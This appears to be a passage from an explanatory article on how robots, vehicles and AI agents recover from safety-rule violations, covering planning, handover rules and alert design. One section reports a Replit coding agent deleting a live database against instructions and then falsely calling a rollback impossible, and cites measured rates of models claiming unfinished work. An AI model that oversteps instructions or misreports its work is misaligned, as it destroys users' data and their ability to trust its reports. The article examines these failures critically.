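Putting rules in separate classes can also lead to a different decision than giving them different priorities within one class. Suppose a car can get past an obstacle either by driving in the wrong lane for 30 seconds or by driving on the pavement for 2 seconds. If the pavement rule is in a higher class, the car takes the wrong lane, however long that lasts. If both rules are in one class, with priority 10 for the pavement rule and 1 for the lane rule, the pavement scores 20 (10 × 2) and the wrong lane 30 (1 × 30), so the car drives on the pavement. A developer who doesn't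 want to trade pedestrians' safety for a shorter time in the wrong lane should use separate classes.

The method has two limitations for recovery. First, both papers assume that actions have their intended effect, so the ranking no longer holds if, for example, the stop command may fail. Second, Reyes Castro and colleagues minimise unsafety only among plans that reach the goal. This is right when the goal is to restore safety, but a planner whose goal is to deliver a parcel will break a rule whenever it has to, because it only compares plans that complete the delivery. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which goals justify breaking which rules.

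### Refusing to plan without a guarantee

Vermaelen and Holvoet contrast this line of work with Tumato, which produces no policy if it can't guarantee safety.

Before deployment, there is a good case for having the planner refuse to return a policy when none satisfies the rules. A planner that always returns the least bad plan will return one even for a badly designed machine, and the developer may never notice that the machine needs a second switch. A refusal alerts the developer to the problem. It also means that everyone who receives a policy knows all its entries satisfy the rules.

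The case for minimum-violation planning is strongest when a running robot has already broken the rule, because nobody can redesign the robot in the next second and some actions are clearly better than others. A robot with no policy entry for that situation might do nothing, which would be even worse than the fourth plan in the table above.

These two positions are compatible if the planner separates its guarantees from its best guesses. It could refuse to certify the policy and list the states that lack a guarantee, as Tumato does, but also compute the least-violating action for each. If the people responsible accept the remaining risk, the robot goes into service with an action for every state, each labelled "guaranteed", "possible" or "least harm". The robot also uses these labels to decide when to alert somebody.

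### Trying what will probably work

When actions can fail, the quickest recovery may not be the most certain one. Suppose the robot is at the charger with its belt running, and its stop command fails one time in ten. It can keep sending the command, or it can spend 2 + 10 = 12 units of time driving through the corridor to workstation 2.

| Plan | Duration in 90% of cases | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
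| Repeat the stop command until it works | 1 | no limit |
| Drive to workstation 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Try the stop command twice, then drive | 1 | 14 |

The third plan is nearly always as fast as the first, and it has a time limit like the second. If the relay behind the stop command is permanently broken, the robot loses only two units of time by trying the command first. The robot must count failed commands as part of its state.

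The system's actions can still matter when recovery is impossible. In the 1.2 m/s current, for example, the survey boat drifts further into the shipping lane at 0.2 m/s if it keeps driving toward the edge of the lane at full speed. If ships pass 60 m further into the lane, the boat reaches their path after five minutes, compared with 50 seconds if its motor is off. A controller that turned off the motor because no recovery exists would lose more than four minutes in which somebody could send a tow boat or warn the ships.

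### When stopping is unsafe

Many machines respond to every serious fault by stopping. This works only if the stopped state is safe, which depends on the place as well as the machine. Switching off the factory robot's motors at the charger doesn't stop its belt. A drone falls if its rotors stop. A car that stops in the fast lane at night may cause a crash.

Engineers who work on automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The risk is minimal relative to the other available options, so the best place to stop may be a hard shoulder or, if there is none, the vehicle's own lane with its hazard lights on.

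The manoeuvre that leads to this condition can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about six metres, because its software had misclassified the collision and didn't detect that she was underneath. Staying where it was would have been much safer. Cruise's first written reports to the US road safety regulator left out the dragging.

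Reporting rules can miss the same problem. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Two months earlier, *ADS* (2026), a comment from the engineering society SAE, had discussed the draft's rule for reporting vehicles that fail to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when they need to. According to the comment, the draft didn't require a report if a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occurred on the way. Under that rule alone, the Cruise car's manoeuvre would have counted as a success, although the collision would presumably have required a report.

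These reports matter more under the new rules than they would have under older ones. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, includes a meeting report saying that the rules rely less on tests with fixed pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service. The forum's experts amended the fallback requirements again before the vote.

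### Handing control back to a driver

A system can also hand over to a person, but only if the person is ready and has enough time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for this handover in automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on their own at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The version described here entered into force in January 2023.

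Under the rules, the system may start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over, the road and weather are suitable, the data recorder works, and a self-check has found no failure that affects safe operation. If one of these conditions stops being true during the drive, the system must normally issue a transition demand, a request that the driver take over.

| Time | What happens |
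|---|---|
| Start of the demand | The driver gets a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and screens showing anything unrelated to driving switch off |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration, unless the car is standing still |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights |
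| Standstill | The system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move again without manual input |

During the manoeuvre, the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s², except very briefly or after a severe failure. It has to head for the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances. If it can't change lanes, it stops in its current lane. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, presumably because a car stopped in a fast lane is in much more danger than one in a traffic jam.

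If the system knows in advance that it can't continue past some point, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never reacts. At a constant 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m ahead, because the car covers 361 m in 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m.

If the sensors detect an unexpected problem 200 m ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches it in 5.5 seconds, before the driver's 10 seconds are over. Under the regulation, safety therefore never depends on the driver alone. The system has to keep driving during the transition demand, may slow down, and must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. After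 a severe failure, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

The system responds more slowly when a driver loses consciousness. It must consider the driver unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand, and waits at least another 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car. The car can therefore continue for 55 seconds before it begins to stop, travelling about 2 km at 130 km/h. This delay is acceptable as long as the system still works, because the driver is only its backup.

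### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take over from automation, but not for all. In an experiment Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), handing control to the automation and taking it back when asked. In one condition they only watched the road, and in the other they also read. Nothing dangerous was happening, so they could take over in their own time. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds without reading and 6.1 seconds with it, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

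Regulation 157 would have allowed a car to begin its stop before the slowest of these drivers had finished getting ready. Some of them would probably have been faster in an emergency, but a simulator can't reproduce an hour of boredom on a real motorway.

People who take over faster may do it less well. In 2013, Christian Gold and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave distracted drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds of warning before they reached an obstacle. With 5 seconds, the drivers decided sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse. A time limit based on when people touch the wheel wouldn't account for how well they take over.

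The regulation partly takes this into account. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the driver is also attentive, for example looking at the road or the mirrors. But a driver who has looked at the road for only a moment may not know that a lorry is overtaking on the left. The driver may improve the outcome, but a designer should plan a manoeuvre that works without the driver's help.

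### What an alert should contain

The person who receives an alert has to decide whether to act, how quickly and in what way, and each decision depends on different information. The table gives two invented alerts, one for the survey boat in the strong current and one for the factory robot at the charger when both workstations are closed. The robot can then end the violation only with the unreliable stop command.

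| | Survey boat | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Violated condition | The boat is 5 m inside the shipping lane | The belt is running at the charger |
| Chance of recovery | Impossible without help | Possible but not guaranteed; three stop commands have failed |
| Assumptions | The current stays at 1.2 m/s | The relay is unreliable but not broken |
| Time left | 5 minutes until the boat reaches passing ships | None, because people could already get hurt |
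| What the system is doing | Heading for the edge at full speed | Staying at the charger and repeating the stop command |
| What you can do | Send a tow boat and warn the ships | Keep people away and cut the robot's power |

The violated condition tells people where the danger is. "Fault 217" or "planner error" would leave them to work that out for themselves.

The second row affects what they do next. If recovery is impossible, waiting is pointless and somebody has to bring help. If recovery is possible but not guaranteed, the system should keep trying while the person gets ready to step in. If the planner ran out of time or its solver failed, the alert should state that the chance of recovery is unknown.

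People at the scene often know whether the assumptions are true. A harbour pilot may know that the tide will turn in two minutes, after which the boat can return by itself. A mechanic who smells burnt plastic knows that the relay won't respond to a fourth command.

The alert should include the system's own next action because a person who doesn't know it may get in the way. If one workstation were open, for example, the robot might drive off just as somebody reached for its power switch. The last row should name something the system can't do itself, since otherwise the system would already be doing it.

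All this is too much for a driver who has 10 seconds to respond and only needs to be told to take the wheel. The rest should go to a remote operator, if there is one, and into a log for the engineers. A good test for each item is whether its recipient would act differently without it.

### Too many alerts

People can also miss an alert when too many others arrive with it. In 1994, an explosion and fires injured 26 people at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the control room's two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, they could not have read a six-line message about each alarm, however well written.

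False alarms do damage more slowly, because people learn to ignore alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85 to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices require no intervention. Users of AI agents might similarly learn to ignore the approval requests that Waghmare and Sufi's program would have sent them.

Waiting for a little more evidence can help a lot. Suppose the factory robot's relay is broken in 1% of belt problems, and a working relay fails one time in ten, independently of earlier attempts. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 belt problems, depending on how many failed attempts the robot waits for before it alerts somebody.

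| Failed attempts before an alert | Alerts | Share with a broken relay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 11 | 91% |

With three attempts, nearly every alert is about a relay that needs repair, but this takes two more units of time. That delay is worthwhile for a conveyor belt but far too long for a car at 130 km/h. A relay that has failed three times is probably broken, so after the third failure the alert in the previous table should no longer be worded as if the relay were merely unreliable.

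Grouping alerts by cause also helps. If a power cut leaves 40 robots in unrecoverable states, the operator needs one alert about the power cut with a list of the robots, sorted by the time each has left. The system can do this only if it records why each state is unrecoverable.

### An AI agent that was wrong about its own rollback

The information in an alert is useless if it's false. This is a particular problem for AI agents based on language models, because the model that made the mistake often also writes the report about it.

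In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had instructed the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent then reported that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

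The false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. The agent described the state as unrecoverable when a guaranteed recovery existed. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand or kept working until the backup expired. The opposite error, reporting a recovery that never happened, is just as bad, because people won't look for a problem they believe is solved.

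One user's account doesn't show how common such errors are, but OpenAI published some measurements when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In one test, it removed the images from questions about images, so the only correct response was to point out that they were missing. Its earlier model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI classified 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive, a category that includes claiming to have completed work that the model hadn't done. OpenAI was testing its own models, and both are now old. The improvement is large, but an error rate of 2% would still be too high for a message that somebody relies on to decide whether to try restoring a database.

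The remedy is to have the model write as little of the report as possible. An ordinary program can check whether a backup exists, when it was made and whether a test restore succeeds. The model can explain what it was trying to do, but the backup system should supply the statement about recovery. If no check is possible, the alert should label that statement as the model's own and unverified.

### Calling for help after three rejected plans

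Checking a plan before anything moves is safer still. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, describe a robot arm for tabletop tasks whose plans have to pass an inspection first. It works as follows:

1. A small model selects the safety rules that seem to apply to the task and the scene, from a library of written rules.
2. A language model, GPT-5.5, writes a plan, given the task, an image of the table and the selected rules.
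3. A second model, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out.
4. If the plan fails, the inspector writes a corrected list of rules, and the planner tries again.
5. After three failed inspections, the system calls a human for help.

In one demonstration, the robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf. Without safety rules, it would have reached for the tape straight away, although a pair of scissors lay nearby. Under the safer plan, the robot first put the scissors into a brush pot.

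The inspections matter because the first step is unreliable. In 150 new combinations of task and scene, it found only 37% of the rules that applied, and it selected exactly the right rules in fewer than 3% of the combinations. Choosing rules by their similarity to the task description found only 24%.

Wu and colleagues tested three models as inspectors on 390 samples from 30 new scenes.

| Inspector | Correct decision to pass or fail | Fully correct repair after a correct rejection |
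|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.7% | 67.1% |

The best inspector was good at detecting problems but much less reliable at correcting them, which is reasonable for a system that can call a person. But only approving an unsafe plan can hurt somebody, and the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong decisions did that and how many rejected a safe plan.

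Repeated attempts make that kind of mistake more likely. Suppose the planner can't find a safe plan, and the inspector wrongly passes 10% of unsafe plans. The chance that at least one of three unsafe plans passes is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With an error rate of 2.3%, it is still almost 7%. The human gets a call only if the inspector correctly rejects all three plans. These figures assume the inspector's errors are independent. If the planner keeps submitting nearly the same plan, the inspector may give the same verdict each time, and the risk would be closer to that of a single inspection.

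Another test ran the whole system on 50 scenes, in groups of ten, while it learned from its corrections. In 16 scenes (3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 per group), the inspector passed the final plan and human reviewers confirmed that it was safe and complete. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the other 34 ended in a call for help. The system is cautious but needs a lot of supervision if most of them did, and it is unsafe if many ended in a plan that the inspector wrongly passed.

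The system also retrains its inspector during use on the inspector's own corrections, after another model approves them. If both models miss the same errors, this could make the inspector more confident in its mistakes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested its stability over longer periods. A developer who relies on the inspector as a fallback should therefore retest it after every update on a fixed set of plans that includes known unsafe ones.

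The call for help comes at a good moment, because the robot hasn't started the rejected plan and can usually wait. But the paper describes the call only as a function with no inputs, so it doesn't specify what the person will be told. The system already has the information to show the person the three rejected plans, the rules each one broke, and whether the inspector raised the same objection each time. If the objection was always the same, the person may only have to fix one thing, such as by moving the scissors.
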